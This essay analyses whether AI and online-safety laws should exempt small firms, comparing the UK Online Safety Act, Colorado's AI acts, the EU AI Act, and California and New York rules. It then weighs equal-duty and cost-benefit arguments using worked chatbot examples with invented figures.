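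Ofcom nonetheless advised ministers to keep user numbers in every threshold, because content spreads less quickly and widely on a service with fewer users (quoted in Online Safety Act Network, *Background briefing*, 2025). The next government followed this advice. Its minister, Baroness Jones, told the Lords that the Act obliged ministers to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads, and that they had looked for a workable test for small but risky services and not found one. A test based on features alone might have caught hundreds of small, harmless sites. The Act also did not let ministers delegate the choice to Ofcom or to coroners. Another minister, Vallance (2025), corrected his own statement that Category 1 was for large sites, writing that it was about the spread of content.

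The objectors included suicide prevention, mental health and anti-hate charities, as well as peers from several parties. The Network argued that the Act required ministers to consider how content spreads but did not stop them from considering other factors. Clement-Jones warned that harmful material would move to services with lighter duties. He also complained that the thresholds might catch Wikipedia, which has an enormous audience but, in his view, poses little risk. The Lords voted 86 to 55 to regret the regulations (UK Parliament, 2025), but such a vote doesn't block them, and the minister signed them two days later.

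A suicide forum and a knitting forum can run on identical software, so no list of features will distinguish them, and somebody has to look at what people post. This seems to me a good argument against an automatic threshold for risk. It is a weaker argument against letting a regulator designate individual services after an investigation, though that would have required a change in the law.

The register appeared in July 2026, after a court challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia delayed it by about a year, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It has 39 entries, including ChatGPT's search function but not the rest of the chatbot. Wikipedia is only on a list of services near the Category 1 threshold and has no extra duties. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) confirm that the regulator cannot add a small service to the register, no matter how risky the service is.

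Ofcom can still enforce the basic duties. In May 2026 it fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000 for failing to protect people in Britain from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, links the forum with more than 130 deaths in the UK. The duties the provider breached apply to services of every size, though Ofcom considered the provider's size when it set the fine. By July the provider had blocked most British visitors but had not paid, and Ofcom announced that it had no further legal routes under the Act (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's online safety director wrote to a Lords committee that fines are particularly hard to recover from foreign sites with no assets in Britain, and suggested new powers (Griffiths, 2026).

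The case partly supports the government's view that small services do not escape the law. Category 1 would have added duties such as publishing transparency reports and enforcing the site's own terms of service, but these seem unlikely to have changed a forum whose provider had pinned some of the illegal material itself. However, the case concerned illegal content, and the objectors were also worried about legal material that harms adults, which the basic duties do little to address. The most relevant lesson for AI is probably about enforcement, since a tiny foreign deployer running downloaded weights would be just as hard to fine.

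In May 2026, the IWF (2026), which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, joined other child protection groups in *Growing up in the online world* in asking for the enhanced duties to cover high-risk platforms of any size. They also pointed out that the Act covers AI chatbots only in part. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who had campaigned for thresholds based on risk, told the Communications and Digital Committee (2026) in November that the Act allows more action than the regulator is willing to take. But the lawyer Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, warns against designing the whole law around giant social networks. The government once estimated that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered had fewer than ten employees, and some services are forums run by volunteers.

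### Revenue or compute

The debate over size measures for AI has mostly been about developers. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that revenue is the best way to tell large developers from start-ups. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm that stands to gain from the exemptions they propose because it invests in start-ups; it led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023. Their objections to the other measures are still worth considering.

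The best of these objections is that fine-tuning makes a model's cost ambiguous. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million to train, the cost of the finished model could be either $10 million or $50 million. A real example is a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made by training Meta's Llama on text generated by one of DeepSeek's own models. By one estimate, the last training run cost less than $1,000, but the total would be nearer $1 billion if it included all of both companies' related research. A cost threshold can't be applied until the law specifies which costs to count, and a small firm has no way to find out what its supplier spent.

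Compute has the same problem, and thresholds based on it also become outdated quickly. Appenzeller and Perault recall that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for models with more than a billion weights. Two years later, most commercial models exceeded that limit. Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue because a company with large sales has found customers and can pay lawyers.

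Their preferred numbers are harder to defend. They call a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold too low, and speak favourably of thresholds of $100 billion and $550 billion. Even the lower of these would exempt a company with $99 billion in revenue, which is not a start-up in any ordinary sense. They also object that compute and cost thresholds mistake "math and money" for the harms that regulation is supposed to prevent, but the same objection applies to revenue. Revenue shows which firms can afford a duty, so it is a good basis for assigning expensive paperwork but a poor one for deciding who should test a medicines chatbot.

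In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), by contrast, prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published the comments, which represent the two authors' views and not the Institute's. They argue that a threshold should be clear and measurable and should track the risk that the law is meant to reduce. In their view, more compute generally produces a more capable model, developers can usually tell well in advance whether they will cross the threshold, and compute is difficult to disguise. They accept that any particular number will become obsolete and want the law to require regular updates. They also suggest testing what a model can do as a complement, since capabilities are harder to measure but more directly related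 to the risk.

The case for measuring training compute concerns frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and doesn't carry over to firms that fine-tune. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. Suppose Firm A fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples of 1,300 tokens each, going through them three times. D is then 19.5 million and C is about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly ten million times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Firm B would get the same figure from the same training. If the law added the base model's compute, any firm that fine-tuned a big enough model would be over the threshold, however many people used its chatbot.

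Where several models are similar, Arnold and Bernardo would let the paperwork for one cover the rest, but they think rules about particular uses may have to apply to adapted versions too. That seems right for a medicines chatbot, whose dangers depend on its use. However, their possible exemptions include cheap, high-volume services, such as some chatbots, that could not survive the cost of regulation. Firm A could well qualify, although its high volume is also the reason it gives so much dangerous advice.

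## How current AI laws treat small deployers

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties. The state never enforced it, and the law that replaces it on 1 January 2027 has no size threshold. Most of the concessions to smaller firms in the European Union's AI Act are for providers rather than deployers. California's rules on automated decisions do not cover most small businesses. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York frontier AI laws separate the largest AI developers from the rest.

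Most of these laws concern decisions about people rather than advice to them, so much of their content does not apply to Firm A's medicines chatbot. A better test case is a cleaning company with 30 employees that fine-tunes a general language model on its own past hiring decisions and uses it to rank job applicants. Colorado, California and the EU all regulate automated hiring, but they would treat this company in very different ways.

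### Colorado's 2024 exemption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent unlawful discrimination resulting from the use of AI systems. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It relieved small deployers of only some of its duties.

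| Deployer's duty under the 2024 act | Still owed by a small deployer with the relief? |
|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes |
| Run a risk management program | No |
| Write an impact assessment every year and after substantial changes | No |
| Review each system every year for discrimination | No |
| Publish a statement about its systems online | No |
| Tell people before the system helps to decide about them | Yes |
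| Give reasons, correct data and allow an appeal after an adverse decision | Yes |
| Report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general | Yes |

The relief mostly removed documentation duties, but it also removed a conduct duty, the yearly review. Losing that review would have weakened the reporting duty too, because a firm that never looks for discrimination is unlikely to discover any. The act also presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it met its specific duties, so a small deployer could qualify for that presumption with less work.

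The Colorado General Assembly limited the exemption to deployers that had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and did not use their own data to train the system. The deployer also had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and show consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given it. These conditions had to hold for as long as the system was in use.

The cleaning company would therefore have lost the relief by training on its own hiring records. So would most small firms that fine-tune, since they usually do it to make use of their own data. The act did not define "train", and it referred elsewhere to data that a deployer used to "customize" a system, so a lawyer could have argued that fine-tuning was customising rather than training. That argument looks weak, because fine-tuning is training in the ordinary technical sense. A firm that fine-tuned only on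 public data might have kept the relief, as might one that only wrote instructions for a model.

The conditions make sense if the legislature expected small deployers to rely on the developer's assessment, which no longer describes the system once a deployer trains it on new data. But they were loosely drafted. The deployer had to pass on "any" assessment it received, so a deployer that received none could apparently still qualify. Another condition required that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, that would have excluded every model whose weights stay fixed after release, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

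### Attempts to widen the exemption

Businesses criticised the act from the start, and Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser urged lawmakers to lighten it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have broadened the deployer exemption that is based on employee numbers.

Another bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, went much further and would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue from the entire act, including the duty of reasonable care. It set no condition about training data, so the cleaning company could have fine-tuned without losing the exemption.

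Since a business had to meet only one of the two tests, the 250-employee limit would have decided nearly every case. The revenue test would have mattered only for a business with at least 250 employees and less than $20,000 in revenue per employee, and few businesses survive on that. Character.AI would have fallen well below the employee limit in 2024, despite its millions of users.

Neither bill became law. In August 2025 the legislature instead postponed the start of the act's duties from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement until his office had finished its rules or the legislature had amended the act. So there is no evidence of whether the 50-employee limit would have discouraged hiring or whether the training condition would have discouraged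 fine-tuning.

### The 2026 act

Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and covers much the same kinds of decision as the 2024 act, except those about legal services. It drops the 2024 act's relief for small deployers, along with the specific duty of care against discrimination, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general.

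The enacted text contains no exemption for firms with up to 40 employees, although some trade press has reported one. Its definitions of "employee" and "employer" include no headcount, and it has no revenue limit. Alston & Bird also reads the act as having no carve-out for small deployers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) adds that the act applies to nonprofits.

Under the new act, a deployer must tell people that an automated system will help make a decision about them, and a prominent notice near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. That person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and have a human reconsider the decision. The deployer must keep compliance records for at least three years.

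This changes little for a small firm that would have kept the old relief. It would have owed the notice, explanation, correction and appeal anyway. It must now also keep records, but it no longer has the specific duty of care, although ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. The cleaning company gains more, because it would have lost the old relief by fine-tuning. Colorado ended the difference between large and small deployers mostly by reducing everyone's duties to about the level it had set for small ones.

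The remaining requirements are largely to give notices and keep records. The main conduct duty is human review, and the act doesn't require anyone to test a model before or after fine-tuning.

Enforcement is also likely to be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, he must first give a firm 60 days to correct any violation he thinks it can correct, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly. Small firms without a lawyer may benefit most, since they can wait for a letter explaining what they did wrong. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of an extra employee, which will not pay for inspecting many small firms.

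### The rules for chatbots

The 2026 act does not cover Firm A's chatbot if nobody configures or markets it for important decisions about people and its acceptable use policy forbids using its output for such decisions. But the Chatbot Safety Act, a companion law that takes effect the same day, may cover it.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists that law's main duties. Operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect teenagers from certain content, and have a procedure for responding to users at risk of suicide. They must also report to the attorney general every year. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. Firm A therefore could not advertise its chatbot's answers as equal to a pharmacist's, even if it had trained the model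 on pharmacist-approved answers.

Some services are exempt because of their purpose. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, mentions an exemption for business-focused services, which the draft rules would define in more detail. That exemption would not apply to Firm A, which serves the public. If the law covers Firm A, the firm would apparently have to file the same kind of annual report with twelve employees as a company with thousands.

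### When modifying a system makes a firm a developer

Colorado's two acts use different tests for when a firm that modifies a system becomes a developer. Under the 2024 act, a firm became a developer if it deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn whatever prejudice influenced them, so the cleaning company would very likely have been a developer as well as a deployer. The act gave small developers no special relief, although any firm that used its system only in-house did not have to write documentation for other firms.

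Under the 2026 act, a firm instead becomes a developer if it deliberately makes a material change to a system's intended, advertised, configured or contracted use, and the system then materially influences decisions that the act covers. A change in the model's behaviour alone does not count.

If the cleaning company bought a hiring tool and fine-tuned it to rank applicants, it would not become a developer, because the tool's purpose would stay the same. Fine-tuning a general model to rank applicants would change the model's purpose. But the act does not count a firm as a developer if the firm develops and uses a system internally and does not make it available to others for such decisions, so the company would probably still be only a deployer. It would become a developer if it sold the model to other cleaning companies.

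A small vendor would then have to describe the model's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data to each customer. It would also have to notify customers of material updates, including changes to the model's parameters that are likely to affect its performance for its intended use. A vendor that retrained its model every month might have to send a notice each time.

These definitions leave a gap when a firm adapts a general model for its own use. The original supplier does not count as a developer if an unrelated firm changes the system's purpose, and that firm can rely on the exclusion for internal use. The cleaning company could therefore be using a model for which nobody has to provide the documentation required of developers. It would know its own training data but might have no account of the base model's limitations in hiring.

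According to Byte Back, the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would create the category of "midstream developer" for a firm that builds another firm's covered system into its own and supplies the result to others. This firm would have to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The category could include small software vendors, but not the cleaning company as long as it doesn't supply its model to others.

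### Size in the draft rules

The 2026 act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft rules make size relevant again by listing the deployer's size and capacity as factors in what is reasonable, along with the seriousness and reversibility of the harm and the availability of qualified reviewers. They also presume that review is reasonable if the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A small landlord would therefore have difficulty citing its size to justify skipping review, while the cleaning company might have a better case for doing so after turning down an applicant.

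Having no cutoff at 50 employees avoids a sudden jump in duties, but a small firm can't know in advance whether it has to offer a review. The draft rules also call for a reviewer who is independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, and who doesn't use automated decision-making technology for the review. At a company of 30 where the owner does all the hiring, there may be nobody independent to do it.

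Size may also affect whether the act applies at all. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) describes a revised draft from 6 October. The draft would presume that a system materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision was consistent with it. A firm could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information.

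Crenshaw, who writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons and still trigger the presumption. The objection is reasonable, but a firm's ability to rebut the presumption will probably depend on its size. A large employer can have its personnel department read every application and keep notes. The cleaning company may have built its tool because nobody had time to read every application. An act with no size threshold could therefore cover small firms' systems more often than large firms'.

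The act requires the attorney general to adopt the rules by 1 January, but they were not final when Crenshaw wrote on 26 October. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw wants the obligations to start at least twelve months after the rules are final, and complains that the department has not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

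### What the EU offers smaller firms

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. A provider's duties include managing the system's risks, checking its accuracy, writing technical documentation and running a quality management system. A deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them. The omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for hiring systems and most other high-risk uses until December 2027.

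The Act's main reliefs for smaller firms originally applied to SMEs, which have fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The omnibus extended these reliefs to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

Two of these reliefs let smaller providers simplify their technical documentation and run a quality management system in proportion to their size. The EU has thus mostly lightened documentation duties, and the AI system itself must meet the same requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight whatever the provider's size. Neither relief helps a firm that is only a deployer, because deployers don't have to produce that documentation or run that quality management system. Deployers' own duties have no general exemption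 for small firms.

The relief on fines does apply to deployers. The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for a smaller one. If the cleaning company had a turnover of €1.5 million, its maximum fine would be €45,000 rather than €15 million. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million.

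Capping a small firm's fine at three percent of its turnover keeps the fine from closing the firm, but the cap works badly for a start-up with no revenue. On a literal reading, the start-up's maximum fine would be zero, however many people its system had harmed. A regulator could still order it to withdraw the system.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

In the EU, a firm that adapts a general model for hiring can become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. EU law has no equivalent to Colorado's exclusion for in-house use, so the cleaning company would have all of a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. As an SME, it would have simplified documentation and proportionate quality management requirements, but it would still have far more to do than in Colorado.

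Under the EU AI Act, a small firm that buys a finished hiring tool and uses it unchanged is only a deployer. If the firm fine-tunes the tool, its status depends on whether it has made a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment of the system and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. A small firm may find this hard to judge, since fine-tuning can have side effects that only show up in tests.

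The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the companies that train large language models. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a firm that modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The firm's duties as a model provider are then limited to the modification.

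Almost no small fine-tuner will come near this limit. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took around 7 × 10²³ operations. The limit for modifying it is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Firm A's fine-tuning run of 5,000 examples took about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching the limit would take more than a billion examples of the same length. If a firm can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. For a model below the "systemic risk" class, it is a third of 10²³ operations, about 35,000 times what Firm A used.

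The one-third rule only determines who is the provider of a *model*, but a firm could easily misread it as an exemption for small amounts of fine-tuning. The cleaning company would be far below the limit and would still be the provider of a high-risk *system*, because that status depends on what the system is for.

Firm A is also a provider in EU terms because it puts a chatbot on the market under its own name, and it would be one even if it only called a hosted model. Its main duty under the Act would be to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. But if the chatbot recommended treatment for individual patients, EU law might class it as a medical device, which could also make it high-risk. The size of Firm A's audience would not affect any of this.

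### Revenue limits in California and New York

California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that law covers a business if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The cleaning company would almost certainly be exempt.

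The test based on the number of people counts only those whose information the business buys, sells or shares, and "sharing" mainly means passing data on for targeted advertising. Zweifel-Keegan describes the test as "processing" people's information, which is broader than what the statute covers. A firm with twelve employees could use an automated system to decide on loans for a million Californians and remain exempt if it did not buy, sell or share their data and its revenue stayed below the limit. Because the test measures trade in data, it is a poor guide to how many people an AI system affects.

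The rules are also narrower than Colorado's for the businesses they cover. They apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by leaving the decision to someone who understands the system's output and has the authority and information to decide. As in Colorado, this is generally easier for larger firms.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, not to firms that only deploy one. These developers must publish certain information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue figure.

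Combining computing power with revenue is sensible for frontier developers but has little relevance to small deployers. Firm A's fine-tuning run used about one hundred-millionth of the computing power set as the threshold. California counts fine-tuning towards that threshold, but only includes computing power the developer itself used, so the supplier's total would not be added to Firm A's.

### The thresholds compared

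The table includes the main rejected proposal in Colorado as well as the laws.

| Law or proposal | Measure | Threshold | What firms below it need not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (never enforced) | Full-time-equivalent employees | 50, and no training on own data | Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review, online statement |
| Colorado bill to amend SB 24-205 (not passed) | Employees or revenue | 250 employees or $5 million | Anything in the act |
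| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | None | No exemption by size, though draft rules consider size in human review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk providers | Employees, with turnover or balance sheet | 250 for SMEs, 750 for small mid-caps | Full-length technical documentation, full-scale quality management |
| EU AI Act, fines on providers and deployers | The same | The same | Pay more than the lower of the two maximum fines |
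| EU guidelines on modified general-purpose models | Computing power used in the modification | One third of the original model's | A model provider's duties |
| California rules on automated decisions | Revenue, people whose data the firm trades, or share of revenue from data | About $28 million, 100,000 people, or half of revenue | Anything in the rules, if below all three |
| California SB 53 | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | A frontier developer's duties |
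| California SB 53, further duties | Revenue | $500 million | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue, for frontier developers | $500 million | A large frontier developer's duties |

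## Arguments for equal duties and for exemptions

People who favour equal duties usually ask what a firm owes its users, while those who favour size exemptions usually ask whether a safety check prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Neither approach gives much support to a threshold based on headcount.

### What a firm owes the people it puts at risk

The argument for equal duties has two premises and a conclusion:

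1. A firm owes its safety duties to the people its product might harm.
2. The risk to any one of those people does not depend on how many staff the firm has.
3. So what the firm owes them does not depend on it either.

If a chatbot tells a parent to give a toddler the wrong dose of paracetamol, the danger to the child is the same whether the firm that deployed it employs 12 people or 5,000. A small firm's chatbot may well make more mistakes if nobody there knows how to test it, but that does little to justify giving the firm lighter duties.

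But the conclusion follows only if what a firm owes people depends on the risk to them and not on the cost of reducing it. Few people believe this without qualification. Nobody expects a village pharmacy to keep a toxicologist on call all night, because it would be too expensive.

Courts have long faced this problem in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. They judge a defendant by what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, not by the best that defendant could manage. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court held a farmer liable for a fire that began in his badly built haystack, although he said he had used his best judgment. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. By the same reasoning, a start-up offering a chatbot about medicines could not excuse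 itself by saying it had only twelve staff.

Judges have been more lenient with people who did not create the hazard. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tree on an Australian landowner's property, and the Privy Council held that what he had to do about the fire depended partly on his means. A deployer chooses to launch its chatbot, so it would struggle to rely on this exception.

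Firms can owe the same standard of care without owing the same precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The expected loss is greater for a firm that puts more people at risk. A precaution that costs every firm the same can therefore be required of Firm A, which has 3 million conversations a year, and optional for Firm B, which has 100,000. Courts rarely calculate expected losses, but they treat the number of people at risk as relevant. Negligence law thus supports the view that a small staff is no excuse, but it does not support identical duties for every firm.

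The equal-duty argument is also much stronger for conduct duties than for documentation duties. Its first premise covers only what a firm owes the people it might harm. A customer can reasonably say that the firm owes her a tested chatbot, but it is harder to see why it owes her a long impact assessment whose main reader is a regulator.

Bickerdyke and Lattimore (1997) make a similar distinction in *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, a staff paper for an Australian government commission. They separate the standard a rule sets from its "delivery", meaning the forms and procedures through which firms comply. Lowering the standard for small firms gives up some of the rule's benefit, but simplifying delivery need not. They consider simpler delivery the clearest justification for easing the burden on small firms. *Regulation and small business*, an Australian Treasury article, adds that more firms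 usually comply when compliance is easier.

A supporter of equal duties can reply that some records do protect the customer. If the chatbot harms her and she sues, she has to prove that the firm was careless, and its test results may be her best evidence. That is a good reason to make firms of every size keep their test results and logs, which many will have stored anyway, but a much weaker reason to require the impact assessment.

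### Fixed costs and the case for exemptions

The economic case for exemptions rests mainly on fixed compliance costs. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that when compliance costs less per unit for larger firms, tiered rules can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, making at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The result holds only under certain circumstances, and the model differs from AI regulation. Its regulator taxes harmful output instead of requiring precautions and, as Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, can observe how efficient each firm is.

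A simpler model comes from the legal scholar Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm a fixed amount FC, plus α for each unit of its size S, and that the rule produces a benefit of β for each unit. The rule is worth applying to a firm only if βS is greater than FC + αS. The law should therefore exempt a firm when

S < FC ÷ (β − α)

A firm with very few customers would still pay the full fixed cost of complying, FC, but its compliance would prevent very little harm. Tiering doesn't solve this problem, because even the lightest tier has some fixed cost, if only the time it takes to read the rule.

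Bradford argues that the best measure of size in this model is usually whatever makes a rule's benefits grow, which need not be headcount. For a minimum wage it could be hours worked, and for a pollution rule the amount discharged. If that quantity is hard to measure, a regulator can use a proxy, but only one closely related to it. For a chatbot, the natural measure is the number of conversations.

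### A break-even point for chatbots

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single safety check with a fixed yearly cost F. Let N be the number of conversations a year, p the chance that a conversation causes harm, H the average loss when it does, and r the share of harm that the check prevents. The check is worth requiring when

r × p × H × N > F

Suppose the check costs $60,000 a year and prevents 40% of harm, and that one conversation in 200,000 causes harm averaging $50,000. These figures are invented, but the harm rate fits the earlier assumption that one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, if one in twenty of those conversations hurts somebody. An average conversation then causes 25 cents of expected harm, of which the check prevents 10 cents. The check breaks even at $60,000 ÷ $0.10, or 600,000 conversations a year.

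| | Firm A (12 staff) | Firm B (5,000 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 3,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected cases of harm without the check | 15 | 0.5 |
| Cases prevented | 6 | 0.2 |
| Value of the harm prevented | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the check | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost per case prevented | $10,000 | $300,000 |

Firm A should run the check and Firm B need not, but an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees would excuse Firm A and require Firm B to run it.

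Some checks also add a cost per conversation (Bradford's α). If a pharmacist earning $60 an hour spent five minutes on one conversation in a hundred, the check would add 5 cents per conversation and double the break-even point to 1.2 million. If the added cost were more than 10 cents, no firm would be big enough to justify the check.

The kind of use matters even more. In the next table, the check still costs $60,000 and is still 40% effective. The table's other figures are also invented.

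| Use | Chance of harm | Average loss | Harm prevented per use | Break-even uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's opening hours and returns | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $0.008 | 7,500,000 |
| General advice on medicines | 1 in 200,000 | $50,000 | $0.10 | 600,000 |
| Ranking job applicants | 1 in 500 | $5,000 | $4 | 15,000 |
| Suspected overdoses | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | $10 | 6,000 |

The break-even point for the shop is 1,250 times the one for overdoses, while Firm A has only 30 times as many conversations as Firm B. If both firms answered questions about opening hours, neither should have to run the check, and if both handled overdoses, both should. A lawmaker who had to choose would probably do better to set the threshold by kind of use than by size.

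The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. If one in a hundred cases of harm is a death, and the lawmaker values a death at $13 million, roughly as US agencies do, deaths alone raise the average loss per case of harm from medicines advice to $130,000. The break-even point then falls to about 230,000 conversations.

The rule also implies a budget for checks at a firm below the break-even point. Any check that prevents 40% of the harm at Firm B is worth requiring if it costs less than $10,000 a year. By the earlier estimate, generating and screening 30,000 test answers costs a few hundred dollars and takes about a day of a pharmacist's time. Even if preparation and repeat runs raised the cost to $5,000, Firm B should run the test, provided it prevented 40% of the harm. The 30-person cleaning company ranks perhaps 400 job applicants a year, far fewer than 15,000, but a check costing under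 $1,600 would still be worthwhile. Small deployers might also share the cost of a check.

A customer of Firm B might still object. A conversation with Firm A's chatbot has about a 1 in 333,000 chance of causing harm once the firm runs the $60,000 check, but the chance remains 1 in 200,000 at Firm B, which need not run it. She gets less protection because she picked a less popular chatbot, which the equal-duty argument was meant to prevent. A defender of the formula would answer that the check would cost Firm B $300,000 for each $50,000 harm prevented, and that the money would protect more people elsewhere. The strength of this answer depends on how far one person's safety may be reduced to protect others. The disagreement matters less for the most dangerous uses, because their break-even point is so low that most firms would have to run the check anyway.

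### Objections to exempting small firms

In "Small Is Not Beautiful" (1998), the law professor Richard Pierce opposed special treatment for small firms. According to Bradford's summary, Pierce argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) gives the example of dry cleaners, a common source of toxic pollutants, and says that four or five national chains might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops. It adds that regulators find it harder to enforce rules against small firms.

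Bradford replies that Pierce's claim, even if true, would not remove the case for some exemption. The benefit of regulating a firm falls towards zero as the firm gets smaller, but the fixed cost does not, so there must be a size below which the cost exceeds the benefit. This is correct, but that size could be smaller than any real firm. The dispute is therefore largely about accident rates. If small deployers of medicines chatbots caused harm four times as often as assumed above, their break-even point would fall from 600,000 conversations to 150,000.

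Bradford has a better reply to Pierce's claim that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. Even if a rule meets that standard overall, exempting the firms for which its costs exceed its benefits can increase the net benefit.

Exemptions have costs of their own, however. The regulator has to check who qualifies, firms have to find out whether they do, and some firms may stay small or split up to qualify. Bradford would therefore exempt a firm only if doing so saves more than these costs. Suppose they come to $20,000 for each exempt medicines chatbot. The threshold should then be 400,000 conversations rather than 600,000, because a firm between the two would save less than $20,000 by skipping the check, after subtracting the extra harm.

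The formula also assumes that a firm will comply and keep operating as before. Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, considers that firms may shrink or close instead, which can reverse the result. Firm B's unchecked chatbot causes $25,000 of expected harm a year. Suppose that, before counting this harm, the chatbot is worth only $15,000 a year to the firm and its customers. If the law required the $60,000 check, Firm B would shut the chatbot down. Society would lose $15,000 of value and avoid $25,000 of harm, so the requirement would leave it $10,000 a year better off, even though the check costs more than the harm it could prevent.

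Higher compliance costs don't necessarily strengthen the case for an exemption. In Kaplow's model, exempting no firms can be best, however much compliance costs. Exempting small firms can also shift harmful activity to them, since they can do it more cheaply. But a firm that cuts its output to get under the threshold produces less of something harmful, so this avoidance is sometimes beneficial.

Bradford likewise counts closure as a possible response to a rule, and adds mergers, which can weaken an apparent case for exempting small firms. In his example, regulating each of five small firms costs 100 and brings a benefit of 90. If they merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350 and the benefit would be 450, a net gain of 50. Small deployers could get some of this saving without merging if they bought a tested chatbot from a common supplier.

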